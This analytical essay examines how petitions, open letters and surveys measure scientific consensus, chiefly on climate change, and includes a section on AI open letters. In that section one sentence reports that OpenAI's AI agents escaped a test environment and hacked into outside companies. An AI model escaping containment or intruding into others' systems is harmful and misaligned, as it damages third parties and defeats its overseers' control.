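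Someone who thinks that humans caused most of the recent warming could sign the petition, provided they expect the warming to be mild, so signing it doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the claim that Oreskes or the 2013 team tested. A reader's comment on Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* argues that even James Hansen could sign, because catastrophe is never certain. That is a stretch, since he would also have to ask the government to reject limits on emissions. Still, the count doesn't separate people who thought the treaty too expensive from people who doubted the greenhouse effect, since both could sign the same card.

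Anyone with a bachelor's degree in an eligible field could sign, and about 40% of the signers had no higher degree. The eligible fields included medicine, metallurgy and food science.

| Field of the signers | Signatures | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and general science | 10,102 | 32% |
| Physics and aerospace | 5,812 | 18% |
| Chemistry | 4,822 | 15% |
| Atmospheric, environmental and earth sciences | 3,805 | 12% |
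| Medicine | 3,046 | 10% |
| Biochemistry, biology and agriculture | 2,965 | 9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 935 | 3% |

DeSmog's *The 30,000 Global Warming Petition is Easily-Debunked Propaganda* (2009) reports that the signers include 341 in meteorology, 113 in atmospheric science and 39 in climatology, the specialties closest to global warming. These signers make up 1.6% of the list.

### What share of eligible people signed

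Skeptical Science counted 10.6 million Americans who had graduated since the 1970–71 school year in fields eligible under the project's own rule, so about 0.3% of them signed. Scholars and Rogues (2015) used the 7.2 million people employed in those fields in 2013, which gives 0.4%.

Neither figure estimates how many eligible people agree with the petition. Suppose that $N$ people are eligible, that a share $a$ of them agree with the text, and that a share $s$ of those who agree actually sign. The number of signatures is then $S = N \times a \times s$, so

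$$a = \frac{S}{N \times s}$$

The petition supplies $S$, and its eligibility rule gives a rough value for $N$. Nobody knows $s$, and the answer depends entirely on it.

| Share of those who agree who sign | Implied share of the 10.6 million who agree |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% | 99% |

The 31,487 signatures are compatible with almost any level of agreement above 0.3%, and even that minimum assumes the names are genuine and the signers still agree.

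Another reader of the Skeptical Science page objected that dividing by the largest possible number was "almost as bad" as calling 32,000 a really big number, and he asked for an estimate of how widely the petition had circulated. With that estimate, one could at least work out what share of the people who saw the text signed it.

He also reported the common retort that critics call 32,000 people a tiny fraction and then rely on a survey of 3,000. The survey is better evidence despite being smaller, because Doran and Zimmerman knew how many people they had invited (10,257), and those who disagreed could say so.

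The memberships of scientific societies provide a narrower comparison group, closer to the subject. The 152 signers in atmospheric science and climatology equal about 2.1% of the 7,200 American Geophysical Union members who worked mainly on the atmosphere. The 341 meteorologists equal 2.4% of the American Meteorological Society's membership. These percentages are still minimums, and they are approximate because signers didn't have to belong to either society.

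Some of Skeptical Science's other comparisons are careless. It removes the engineers, doctors, computer scientists and mathematicians from the list, which leaves 13,245 signers, and calls them 0.1% of US science graduates. That figure appears to come from dividing by the full 10.6 million graduates, who still include the engineers and doctors. It also compares the roughly 2,000 people who wrote or reviewed the IPCC's 2007 science report with 20,000 members of the American Geophysical Union, and concludes that about 10% of climate scientists took part. But the IPCC recruits worldwide, and people who review a report don't necessarily endorse it.

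### Finding the signers again

Critics added false names to the list to show how easy it was, including *Star Wars* characters and "Dr." Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls. Robinson admitted that he had no way to filter out fakes among the thousands of signatures arriving. The project later accepted signatures only by post and reported that it had verified 95% of the scientists, but didn't say how. Outsiders can't easily check the signatories because the list doesn't give their employers. For that reason, *Climate petitions and open letters*, a catalogue, files the list under public petitions, separately from letters by scientists.

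In 2001, *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 from the roughly 1,400 signers of the Oregon Petition who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field. Its staff could identify 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would not sign it now, three did not remember it, five never answered, and one had died. Of the eleven who still agreed, one was an active climate researcher, two others had relevant expertise, and eight said they had signed after an informal evaluation.

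The magazine extrapolated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition. Three in 30 would scale up to 140, but the sample is so small that the 95% range runs from about 50 to 360. Even at the lower end, some qualified people held the view in 2001, though finding this out required searching databases and sending repeated messages.

A large number of signatures can still mislead people who don't ask how many people could have signed. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment with 392 Americans, some of whom read text from the petition's website. These readers estimated the scientific consensus at 44.5% on average, compared with 54.5% in a control group. The average difference was not statistically significant, and the effect was concentrated among strong supporters of free markets. Another group read the petition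 text after seeing an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians and an explanation of how such numbers mislead. Their average estimate was 51.6%, close to the control group's.

### The Leipzig Declaration and Clintel

The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 is an odder case because its signers made a claim about the consensus itself. They declared that there was no general scientific consensus on the importance of greenhouse warming, and that most scientists accepted satellite observations showing no warming at all. Their 79 signatures couldn't have shown what most scientists thought, even if every signer had been a leading climatologist.

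The organizers issued a second version in 1997 and asked the original 79 signers to sign it. Thirty-three didn't respond, so they neither renewed nor withdrew their support.

Øjvind Hesselager, a Danish television reporter, tried to contact only the declaration's 33 European signers. He couldn't find four of them, and 12 of the other 29 (41%) denied signing. The 2017 paper by Cook and colleagues reports that 12 of 105 signers denied signing, which implies a rate of 11%, but 105 is the wrong denominator because it includes signers Hesselager didn't try to contact. That total dates from 2003, after the organizers had removed some of the names he discredited, and includes 25 television weather presenters.

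Clintel's *World Climate Declaration* (2024), headed "There is no climate emergency", had 1,944 signatories in August 2024. One of its headings is "Natural as well as anthropogenic factors cause warming". The signatories therefore accept the weak claim that humans contribute to warming, and it is a mistake to count them as rejecting human-caused warming.

### Project Steve

Petitions supporting the majority view have the same problem. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, had often received requests for a long list of scientists who accept evolution, to counter creationists' lists of doubters. According to NCSE's *Project Steve*, the organization could easily have compiled one but declined because it didn't want people to think that scientific issues are decided by "who has the longer list of scientists".

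In 2003 the National Center for Science Education started Project Steve, a parody of petitions signed by scientists who doubt evolution. Signers agree that scientists do not seriously doubt that species evolved, or that natural selection was one of the main causes. They must have a doctorate and be called Steve or a form of that name, such as Stephanie, Esteban or the Finnish Tapani. The name honours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. By August 2026 the list had 1,514 names.

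About 1% of Americans have such a name, so NCSE counts each signer as about 100 potential signers. When a botanist named Steve Darwin became the thousandth in 2009, NCSE's Eugenie Scott said the list represented at least 100,000 scientists, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dispatch from AAAS*. The same calculation now gives about 151,000.

That multiplication works only if Steves are no more likely than other people to be scientists, to hear of the list and to sign it. The last condition is doubtful, because the joke appeals more to people named Steve. The frequency of the name in the United States also doesn't apply to foreign signers such as Stephen Hawking. Even if 151,000 scientists did agree, that figure wouldn't show how many others disagree.

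Comparing two opposing lists doesn't help much to measure consensus either. In 2007, the Discovery Institute's list of scientists who dissent from Darwinism contained eight Steves, while Project Steve, which lists supporters of evolution, had about 800. So 99% of the Steves on the two lists supported evolution. That figure is probably close to the truth, but it would have been different if the organizers had recruited more or less energetically. An archaeologist, R. Joe Brandon, showed how much recruitment matters by collecting 7,733 signatures for evolution in four days in 2005.

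William Dembski, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, replied that nobody had ever disputed which view most scientists held, and that the interesting question was whether any serious scientists rejected it. A list can answer that question, as long as the signers are experts on evolution.

### Four statements about AI

Open letters about AI vary as much in their claims as the climate petitions do, and most of them ask for a policy.

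| Statement | What signers endorsed | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone | Over 30,000 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI scientists and other notable figures | Over 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until two conditions are met | Anyone | 134,015 |
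| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Developing tools that could slow AI development | Employees of companies building the most advanced models | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, organized the pause letter. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model. At first the institute didn't verify signatures properly, so the list briefly included Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said he hadn't signed the letter and disagreed with it.

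The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction statement. Those who signed it agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center listed the signers with their positions. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

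This is the only one of the four that is mainly about catastrophic risk rather than a particular policy. But it gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The list of signatories shows that leading AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Nobody could learn the equivalent about climatologists from the Oregon list without tracking down the people on it.

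The Future of Life Institute organized the superintelligence statement, which its website dates to September 2025, a month before the public launch. Signers want to prohibit the development of AI that would far surpass human abilities until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement does not specify which scientists would count or how many would have to agree.

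Anyone could sign, so the eligible population is roughly everyone on Earth, and 134,015 signatures are about 0.002% of it. This percentage is no more useful than the Oregon Petition's 0.3%. The main protection against false names on an open list this long is that well-known people object when they find themselves on it, as LeCun did in 2023.

Some statements collect endorsements from organizations instead of individuals. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. An organization can endorse a text without asking its members, so its members can't be counted as endorsers.

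### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

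*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes AI workers asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this as a call to slow down now. In the passage that CNN quotes, the workers ask Washington to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could support building such tools without wanting them used yet.

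The timing probably raised the number of signatures. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The incident shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said that the industry might have to pace development. So even if the texts had matched, comparing the 2026 count with those from 2023 would not reveal a trend in opinion.

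Signing was also unusually safe for OpenAI's staff because the company endorsed the idea. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a statement of OpenAI's view that the world may at some point need to pace the rate of AI advancement. Some employees who were indifferent may have signed because their managers had.

The number of people eligible to sign is easier to establish for this letter than for the others, because companies know whom they employ. But the eligible group could mean everyone employed by Google or only the people who build its models. Assuming all the launch-day signers build such models, they make up 11% of the builders at these companies if there are 10,000 builders, but only 2% if there are 50,000. To learn what the rest think, the organizers would have to turn the letter into a survey by sending it to every eligible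 employee with an option to answer "no".

### Refusals and reasons for signing

Prominent researchers have publicly opposed some of these statements. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued against the pause in April 2023. After the extinction statement appeared, LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the pause letter had cited, objected that the letter directed attention to hypothetical future systems and away from the harm that companies were already causing.

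Opponents of a statement can also collect signatures. In July 2023, more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, that called AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. That was over three times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its launch. If signature counts measured expert opinion, as the reasoning behind the Oregon Petition implies, the optimistic view would have had more support.

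Hinton's case shows that a missing name can be misleading. He didn't sign the pause letter, and when he left Google that May, he told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to publicly criticize the company or its competitors until he had quit. He signed the extinction statement a few weeks later. Other employees have described stronger restrictions. In the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former staff say that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

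Companies that decline to sign can also hold mixed views. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an open letter about open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three days later it published its own position. Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", along with its warnings that criminals and authoritarian governments could misuse AI. Counting Anthropic as an opponent of such models because it hadn't signed would have been wrong, or at least too simple.

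People may also sign the same letter for different reasons. In 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked the first hundred signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity itself. Because signers chose whether to reply, the replies can't show how common each motive was among the 30,000. They do show that some people had other reasons for signing a letter widely read as a warning about human extinction.

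## How the wording of the claim changes the percentage

People who sign the same letter have at least agreed to the same words. Climate scientists have answered questions about several different claims, and people who quote the results often treat them as one. The main claims are:

1. The Earth has warmed.
2. Humans contributed to the warming.
3. Humans caused more than half of it.
4. The effects will be severe.
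5. The effects will be catastrophic.

Each of the first three claims is stronger than the one before it. Anyone who thinks that humans caused more than half of the warming must also think that humans contributed to it and that warming occurred. If the same people answer all three questions consistently, agreement can only stay level or fall from each claim to the next. But it can rise when surveys ask different people. In the 2019 survey of geoscientists, 98.7% of specialists accepted the third claim, slightly more than the 97.4% who had accepted a version of the second in a different sample in 2008.

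The last two claims are about how harmful the warming will be, which is a separate question from what caused it. Anyone who accepts the fifth claim, that the effects will be catastrophic, also accepts the fourth, that they will be severe. A climatologist might think that humans caused all of the warming and still expect little harm, and a farmer would lose the same harvest whether a drought was natural or caused by humans.

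### Meteorologists and four versions of the claim

The effect of wording is clearest when a survey puts several claims to the same people. Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues (2014), in *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming*, did this with professional members of the American Meteorological Society. They e-mailed 7,197 members, and 1,854 replied, or 26.3% of the 7,062 with valid addresses. Members who thought warming was happening then said whether it was caused mostly by humans, mostly by nature or about equally by both, or whether scientists didn't yet know enough to tell.

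The team couldn't tell whether each of the 375 people who had chosen that last answer doubted that humans had played any role, or only that the role was large. About ten weeks later the team e-mailed them to ask whether human activity had contributed at all, and 270 answered.

| Claim | Climate specialists (124) | All respondents (1,821) |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is happening | 98% | 88% |
| Humans contributed to it | 93% | 73% |
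| Humans caused about half or most of it | 88% | 62% |
| Humans caused most of it | 78% | 52% |

The specialists had named climate science as their field and published mainly on climate change. The share who agreed was 15 points lower in the last row than in the second, although the people and their opinions were the same.

Even the 93% may be slightly low. It leaves out the 2% of specialists who chose "mostly natural", though most of them presumably thought humans had contributed something. It also counts people who ignored the follow-up e-mail as not agreeing.

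With 124 specialists, the Wilson interval for the 93% runs from 87% to 96%. This overlaps with the interval around the 2008 figure of 97.4%, so the two surveys are compatible on the weaker claim. Most of the gap between the 97.4% and the 78% comes from the wording, so comparing those two figures would give the false impression that agreement had collapsed.

The period mattered too. Stenhouse and colleagues asked about the past 150 years, but the IPCC's claim covers only the warming since the mid-20th century, for which the evidence of a human cause is much stronger. Six respondents wrote to say they would have answered differently about the past 50 years. The 78% therefore probably underestimates agreement with the IPCC.

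### Asking for a number

In 2012, Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues asked 1,868 scientists about the causes of global warming in two ways (*Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, 2014). They first asked how much of the warming greenhouse gases had caused, and counted respondents as agreeing only if they attributed more than half of the warming since the mid-20th century to these gases, as the IPCC had in 2007. They also asked respondents to describe in words the effect of greenhouse gases since pre-industrial times.

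According to the *FAQ for the article "Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming"*, the answer "strong" warming counted as agreement with the IPCC, and so did "moderate" if the respondent hadn't called any other factor's effect strong. The second question therefore measured whether respondents thought greenhouse gases were the largest cause, or tied for the largest, which is a weaker claim than that they caused more than half.

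More people gave an "undetermined" answer to the numerical question, meaning "unknown", "I don't know" or "other". Skeptical Science suggests that it was simply harder to answer. If a share $a$ of all respondents agree and a share $u$ are undetermined, leaving out the undetermined answers raises agreement from $a$ to

$$\frac{a}{1-u}$$

Suppose 100 scientists answer both questions. On the numerical one, 70 agree, 10 disagree and 20 are undetermined. On the verbal one, 80 agree, 12 disagree and 8 are undetermined. Agreement is 70% on the first and 80% on the second if the percentage includes undetermined answers, but about 87% on both if it excludes them. Excluding an undetermined answer is reasonable if it comes from an ecologist who doesn't know the number, but harder to justify if it comes from a climatologist who thinks nobody knows it.

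Pollution particles also make it hard to give a number, because they cool the planet and cancel part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Those gases could therefore have caused more warming than thermometers have recorded. Verheggen and colleagues thought the IPCC's 2007 wording might have led people to underestimate the effect of greenhouse gases, and that the wording was better in the panel's next report.

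About half of the respondents in Verheggen and colleagues' survey had more than 10 peer-reviewed climate papers, and 90% of this group explicitly agreed that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause of recent warming. The sample deliberately included known critics. *Climate science survey questions and responses* (2015), a background report from PBL, the Dutch agency that ran the survey, reports that the team contacted about 6,550 people. The contact lists included about 200 signers of statements against mainstream climate science, and such signers made up almost 5% of respondents.

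That is about 90 people, so nearly half of these critics replied, compared with about 28% of everyone else. These rates are rough because some names appeared on more than one list and some had no working address. Still, they are evidence against the idea that skeptics avoid such surveys.

### The 0.3% figure

The same argument about strong and weak claims produced the lowest figure in the literature. In *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015) wrote that the 2013 review of abstracts showed 0.3% agreement instead of 97.1%. Their paper was the last in an exchange about whether to teach climate science by studying misinformation. Daniel Bedford and John Cook had defended the practice and cited the 97.1%. They argued that no single paper should be accepted without scrutiny, but that findings are more credible when an overwhelming consensus supports them.

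Christopher Monckton, a co-author of the 0.3% paper, explains the calculation in *0.3% consensus, not 97.1%*. The 2013 paper's introduction defined the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming. Only level 1 of the seven-level rating scale matches that definition, and the raters put 64 abstracts there. Monckton and his colleagues read the 64, decided that 23 didn't support the claim, and divided the remaining 41 by all 11,944 abstracts.

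The critics had a point about the definition, since the 2013 paper combined the three levels of endorsement without reporting a count for each. They had to find the figure of 64 in a data file that the team posted some weeks later.

But the 0.3% counts every abstract that didn't quantify the human share of warming as failing to support the claim. Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust* replies that these abstracts should be left out because one can't know what their authors thought about the human share. That leaves 73 abstracts, 64 at level 1 and 9 at level 7. The reply adds that, by Monckton's method, only 0.08% of abstracts reject human-caused warming.

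| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 11,944 | 0.3% | "Most" stated explicitly, by the critics' reading, among all abstracts |
| 64 of 11,944 | 0.5% | The same, by the original ratings |
| 64 of 3,974 | 1.6% | "Most" stated explicitly, among abstracts that endorse or reject a human role |
| 64 of 142 | 45% | "Most" stated explicitly, against every kind of rejection |
| 64 of 73 | 88% | "Most", among abstracts that quantify the human share |
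| 228 of 237 | 96% | "Most", among papers whose authors said that they quantify it |
| 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% | Any endorsement of a human role, among abstracts that take a position |

A reader of the economics blog Econlib proposed the 45% calculation, but he added up the denominator wrongly and got 48.5%. He reasoned that anyone who denies a human role also denies that humans caused most of the warming, so all 78 rejections should count. That is correct, but it treats the two sides differently, because an abstract has to say how much of the warming humans caused to endorse the strong claim but not to reject it.

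The 88% avoids this problem and is the best figure the abstracts can provide for the strong claim. It is imprecise, with a Wilson interval of 78% to 93%, and the researchers who wrote the 73 abstracts may not be typical of the rest. If the critics were right about the 23 abstracts, the figure would fall to 82% (41 of 50).

The 0.3% mainly measures how seldom authors put an amount in an abstract. Authors classed 237 of their 2,142 papers (11%) as quantifying the human share, while raters found that only 0.6% of abstracts did. Dividing the 228 endorsements by all 2,142 papers, as Monckton did with the abstracts, gives 10.6%, about 30 times his figure. Most of that increase comes from reading whole papers rather than only abstracts. In *The 0.3% “Consensus”*, Monckton allows that more than 0.3% of climate scientists may hold the view.

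The 97.1% is also hard to interpret because the rating scale doesn't match any single step on the ladder. A paper that put the human share at 40% would count as a rejection, while one that said only that humans cause warming would count as an endorsement, even if its author had 40% in mind. The 97.1% therefore measures agreement with a claim slightly stronger than "humans contribute" and much weaker than "humans caused most of it".

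### How bad scientists expect it to be

In 2007, Farnsworth and Lichter asked the same 489 scientists whether human-induced warming was occurring and how severe the effects would be. While 84% said it was occurring, their views on severity were more divided. According to a reader's comment on Skeptical Science, only 41% rated the likely effects over the next 50 to 100 years at 8, 9 or 10 on a scale from trivial to catastrophic, while 44% chose 4 to 7 and 13% chose 1 to 3.

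These totals don't reveal how many people accepted both claims. If a share $a$ accept one claim and $b$ accept another, the share who accept both lies between

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(a,\ b)$$

With 84% and 41%, that is anywhere from 25% to 41%.

In 2021, the journal *Nature* wrote to the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's new report on the physical science, and 92 replied. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reports that 88% of respondents called global warming a crisis. More than 80% expected to see "catastrophic impacts of climate change" in their lifetimes (Peachey, *Cop26*, 2021).

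That is about twice the 41% from 2007, but it doesn't show that alarm had doubled. A scientist could expect catastrophic impacts because of a few ruinous floods, while the 2007 question was about the effects overall. The two surveys also sampled different groups of people, 14 years apart.

IPCC authors have also estimated how much warming to expect by 2100, compared with pre-industrial temperatures. Carrington (2024) reported on a *Guardian* survey of lead authors and review editors. The *Guardian* contacted 843 of them, according to Daily Kos' *Guardian survey*, and CleanTechnica's *2.5º C Is Now The Best Case Scenario* (2024) reports how many expected 2°C or less. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors from the same assessment cycle for *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*.

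| Survey | Replies | On 3°C of warming | Expect 2°C or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 92 (40%) | 60% expect at least 3°C | About a quarter |
| *Guardian*, 2024 | 380 (45%) | Almost half expect at least 3°C | About a quarter |
| Wynes and colleagues | 211 (23%) | 58% put the chance of reaching 3°C at 50% or more | 14% |

Opinions are much more divided here than on the cause of warming, partly because the answer depends on what governments do. Wynes and colleagues note that existing policies would lead to about 2.7°C of warming, and that this would fall to 2.1°C if governments kept their promises. Two scientists who agree on the physics could still differ by a degree because one has more confidence that governments will act.

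Specialty also made some difference. The median estimate of the chance of reaching 3°C was 40% among authors who worked on ways to limit warming, 50% among physical scientists and 60% among those who studied impacts. Only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically significant, and the three groups' estimates of peak warming didn't differ significantly.

Wording affected these answers too. The median estimate of peak warming was 2.7°C, but the median estimate of the chance of reaching 3°C was 50%. Someone whose middle estimate is 2.7°C should put that chance below half. Respondents' answers about emissions and warming also conflicted. 66% expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions before 2085, which fits scenarios that keep warming under 2°C, yet 86% expected warming of more than 2°C. A journalist could make the same 211 people seem hopeful or gloomy, depending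 on which answer they quoted.

None of these temperature questions is about harm. To call the effects of 3°C of warming severe or catastrophic, a scientist also has to judge how well societies will cope and how much damage counts as severe or catastrophic. In the survey by Stenhouse and colleagues, political ideology predicted members' views on both harm and the cause of warming better than expertise did.

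### Substituting one claim for another

The substitution error is to measure agreement on one claim and report it as agreement on another. Anyone who accepts a stronger causal claim also accepts the weaker version, so at least as many people accept the weaker one. If 97% accept that humans contribute to warming, at most 97% can accept that humans caused most of it, and the true figure could be far lower.

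Supporters of the consensus have made this error by applying the percentage to a stronger claim than the one measured. After the 2013 review appeared, a tweet in President Obama's name said that 97% of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". Monckton rightly objected that the review hadn't measured agreement about danger. The tweet also presented a percentage of papers as a percentage of scientists.

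Cook also made a smaller version of the error. In their reply to Tol, Cook and colleagues described all three levels of endorsement as agreement that most of the recent warming is man-made, though only level 1 requires it. Econlib accuses Bedford and Cook of the same thing, and the economist David Friedman, commenting there, called their account "either blatantly dishonest or wildly mistaken". The 96% from the authors' ratings was better evidence for the strong claim, but it comes from 237 papers instead of thousands.

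Critics make the opposite error when they cite disagreement about a strong claim as doubt about a weak one. Monckton compared Oreskes's 75%, Schulte's 45% and his own figure of about 1%, and suggested that the consensus might be dwindling. He also offered another explanation, that the earlier studies hadn't separated the claims. This second explanation is clearly right, because his figure counts only explicit statements of an amount, while theirs included implicit endorsements. Fabius Maximus' *The 97% consensus of climate scientists is only 47%* (2015) compares a figure from the Verheggen survey with a 97% figure from studies that measured different claims.

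Burnett (2013), in *No Climate Change Consensus Amongst Meteorologists*, called the split in the meteorologists' survey "almost 50/50" because 52% of respondents thought warming was mostly human-caused and 48% did not. But about 21 of those 48 percentage points came from people who said humans had caused around half of the warming or had contributed to it. Only 5% of all respondents thought the warming was mostly natural, and 4% thought it wasn't happening.

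The Heartland Institute publicized the American Meteorological Society survey in a mass e-mail. Seitter (2013), who was the society's director and a co-author of the survey, complained in *Heartland Institute distorts results of American Meteorological Society survey on global warming* that the e-mail displayed the society's logo and came from an account with the society's initials in its name. Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists and Meteorologists, Apples and Oranges* quotes Stenhouse calling the claims of Heartland's James Taylor "highly misleading", because agreement was low only when one included people who weren't climate experts.

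That answer fits the 93% figure better than the 78% figure. Stenhouse and colleagues were more careful in their paper, where they pointed out that 22% of their most expert group did not accept that warming was mostly human-caused, and warned against assuming that such people simply needed educating.

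## What the convergence of the climate estimates shows

When researchers count only people who publish on the climate, most of their percentages are close together, even though the claims differ. In 2016, researchers from six of the studies made this point in a joint paper. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Consensus on consensus*, reported that 90–100% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing recent global warming. Going by the author list, these are the six studies:

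| Study | Claim | Wider group | Climate experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming | – | 100% of papers taking a position |
| Doran and Zimmerman | Human activity is a significant factor | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 |
| Anderegg and colleagues | Greenhouse gases caused most of it | 66% of 1,372 | 97% of 200 |
| Stenhouse and colleagues | Humans contributed | 73% of 1,821 | 93% of 124 |
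| Verheggen and colleagues | Greenhouse gases caused over half of it | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 |
| Carlton and colleagues | Human activity is a significant factor | 92% of 698 | 97% of 306 |

The joint paper attributes most of the spread to differences in who counted as an expert, what counted as consensus, and how researchers treated papers or people without a position. The choice of claim matters most at the lower end of the range. In the meteorologists' survey, 78% of the specialists said that humans caused most of the warming, so the range would have started at 78% if the paper had used that claim for every study that asked about it.

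The 90–100% range also covers only the co-authors' own work. The paper's table includes lower results from other teams, such as Gallup's 67% of global warming researchers in 1991 and Bray and von Storch's 83.5% in 2008. The co-authors discounted Bray and von Storch's two earlier surveys for poor expert selection and ambiguous questions. That's fair, but it doesn't explain why the headline range excludes the 2008 result, which the co-authors considered more robust.

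Some outside evidence supports the range. In a 2015 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 93% of the 132 working earth scientists with doctorates said warming is due mostly to human activity.

### Tol's range of 7–100%

The joint paper replied to Tol's 2016 *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*. According to the joint paper, Tol found agreement ranging from 7% to 100% in the same studies.

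The 7% comes from respondents to the Verheggen survey whom the researchers had tagged as "unconvinced". Many of them had signed statements against mainstream climate science, and some worked for the Heartland Institute. *Scientists Respond To Tol’s Misrepresentation Of Their Consensus Research* (CollinMaessen, 2015) quotes Verheggen as being surprised that agreement in this group was above zero. The figure can't be used to estimate scientific agreement, because the researchers grouped these respondents by their opinions.

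Other low figures come from particular groups of scientists or from a different denominator. Tol included the economic geologists from the 2008 survey, 47% of whom thought human activity was a significant factor. He also got less than 35% from the 2013 abstracts by counting abstracts that took no position as not endorsing the claim. Among the papers Oreskes reviewed, the rate of endorsement is 100% without the papers that took no position and 75% with them.

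Doran objected to giving the least expert groups the same weight as the most expert. He told CollinMaessen that his survey had 25 categories of expertise and that Tol should therefore have reported all of them. He compared Tol's approach to asking baristas for a second opinion on surgery. The comparison is unfair to economic geologists, who at least work in an earth science. Reporting their opinion is reasonable as long as readers know that it comes from economic geologists.

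CollinMaessen quotes Tol as saying that "the consensus is of course in the high nineties", so 7% was not his own estimate. His range shows how much the percentage can vary when someone chooses both the group and the denominator. The joint paper's range covers only experts and mostly leaves out non-answers.

### How independent the studies are

The joint paper calls the six studies independent. Different teams did collect the data, by different methods, but the climate studies as a whole overlap in several ways:

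- Cook led the 2013 review and worked with Doran on the 2019 repeat of Doran's survey. Eight of the ten authors of the 2014 reply to Tol by Cook and colleagues also signed the joint paper, which has 16 authors.
- Verheggen and colleagues took some of their names from the same public database as Anderegg, and others from the authors of papers in the 2013 review. Bray and von Storch's 2008 survey went to authors whose papers Oreskes had read.
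- The 2013 search covered Oreskes's phrase and years in the same database, so it should have picked up nearly all of her 928 papers.
- Carlton reused Doran and Zimmerman's questions, and Stenhouse and colleagues added a follow-up question so that they could compare their result with the same survey.

These overlaps are too small to produce the agreement by themselves. Oreskes's papers, for instance, would make up less than 8% of the 2013 set. An error that affected every study in the same direction would be a larger problem, because averaging can't remove it.

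Suppose that 85% of climate scientists really agree with a claim. Six studies each have a random error, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and all six also overstate agreement by 8 points because they miss the same dissenters. Their results will scatter around 93%. The random error in their average is only

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

so the 95% interval will typically run from about 91% to 95%, which excludes the true value. With 100 such studies, the interval would shrink to less than a point either side of 93%. The results would look more convincing and be just as wrong.

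Surveys and abstract counts are each open to some errors that the other avoids. Surveys can miss people who don't reply, and raters can misjudge abstracts. These errors are unlikely to explain the convergence, because they would have to be similar in size and in the same direction by coincidence.

Peer review is a more plausible source of shared error. The joint paper defines experts as people who have published peer-reviewed climate research, and most of the six studies identified experts by their publications. If journals and departments had been turning dissenters away, nearly all of these studies would have missed them.

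### Two readings of the expertise gradient

In every study in the table that reports both groups, agreement is higher among the experts than in the wider group. One explanation is that specialists know the evidence better. Another is that climate research attracts and keeps people who already agree.

It's possible to calculate how strong the selection would have to be if nobody ever changed their mind. If a share $w$ of the wider group agrees, and a share $s$ of the specialists within it, then people who agree must have been

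$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{w/(1-w)}$$

times as likely as everyone else to become specialists.

| Survey | Wider group | Specialists | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2015 | 87% | 93% | 2 |
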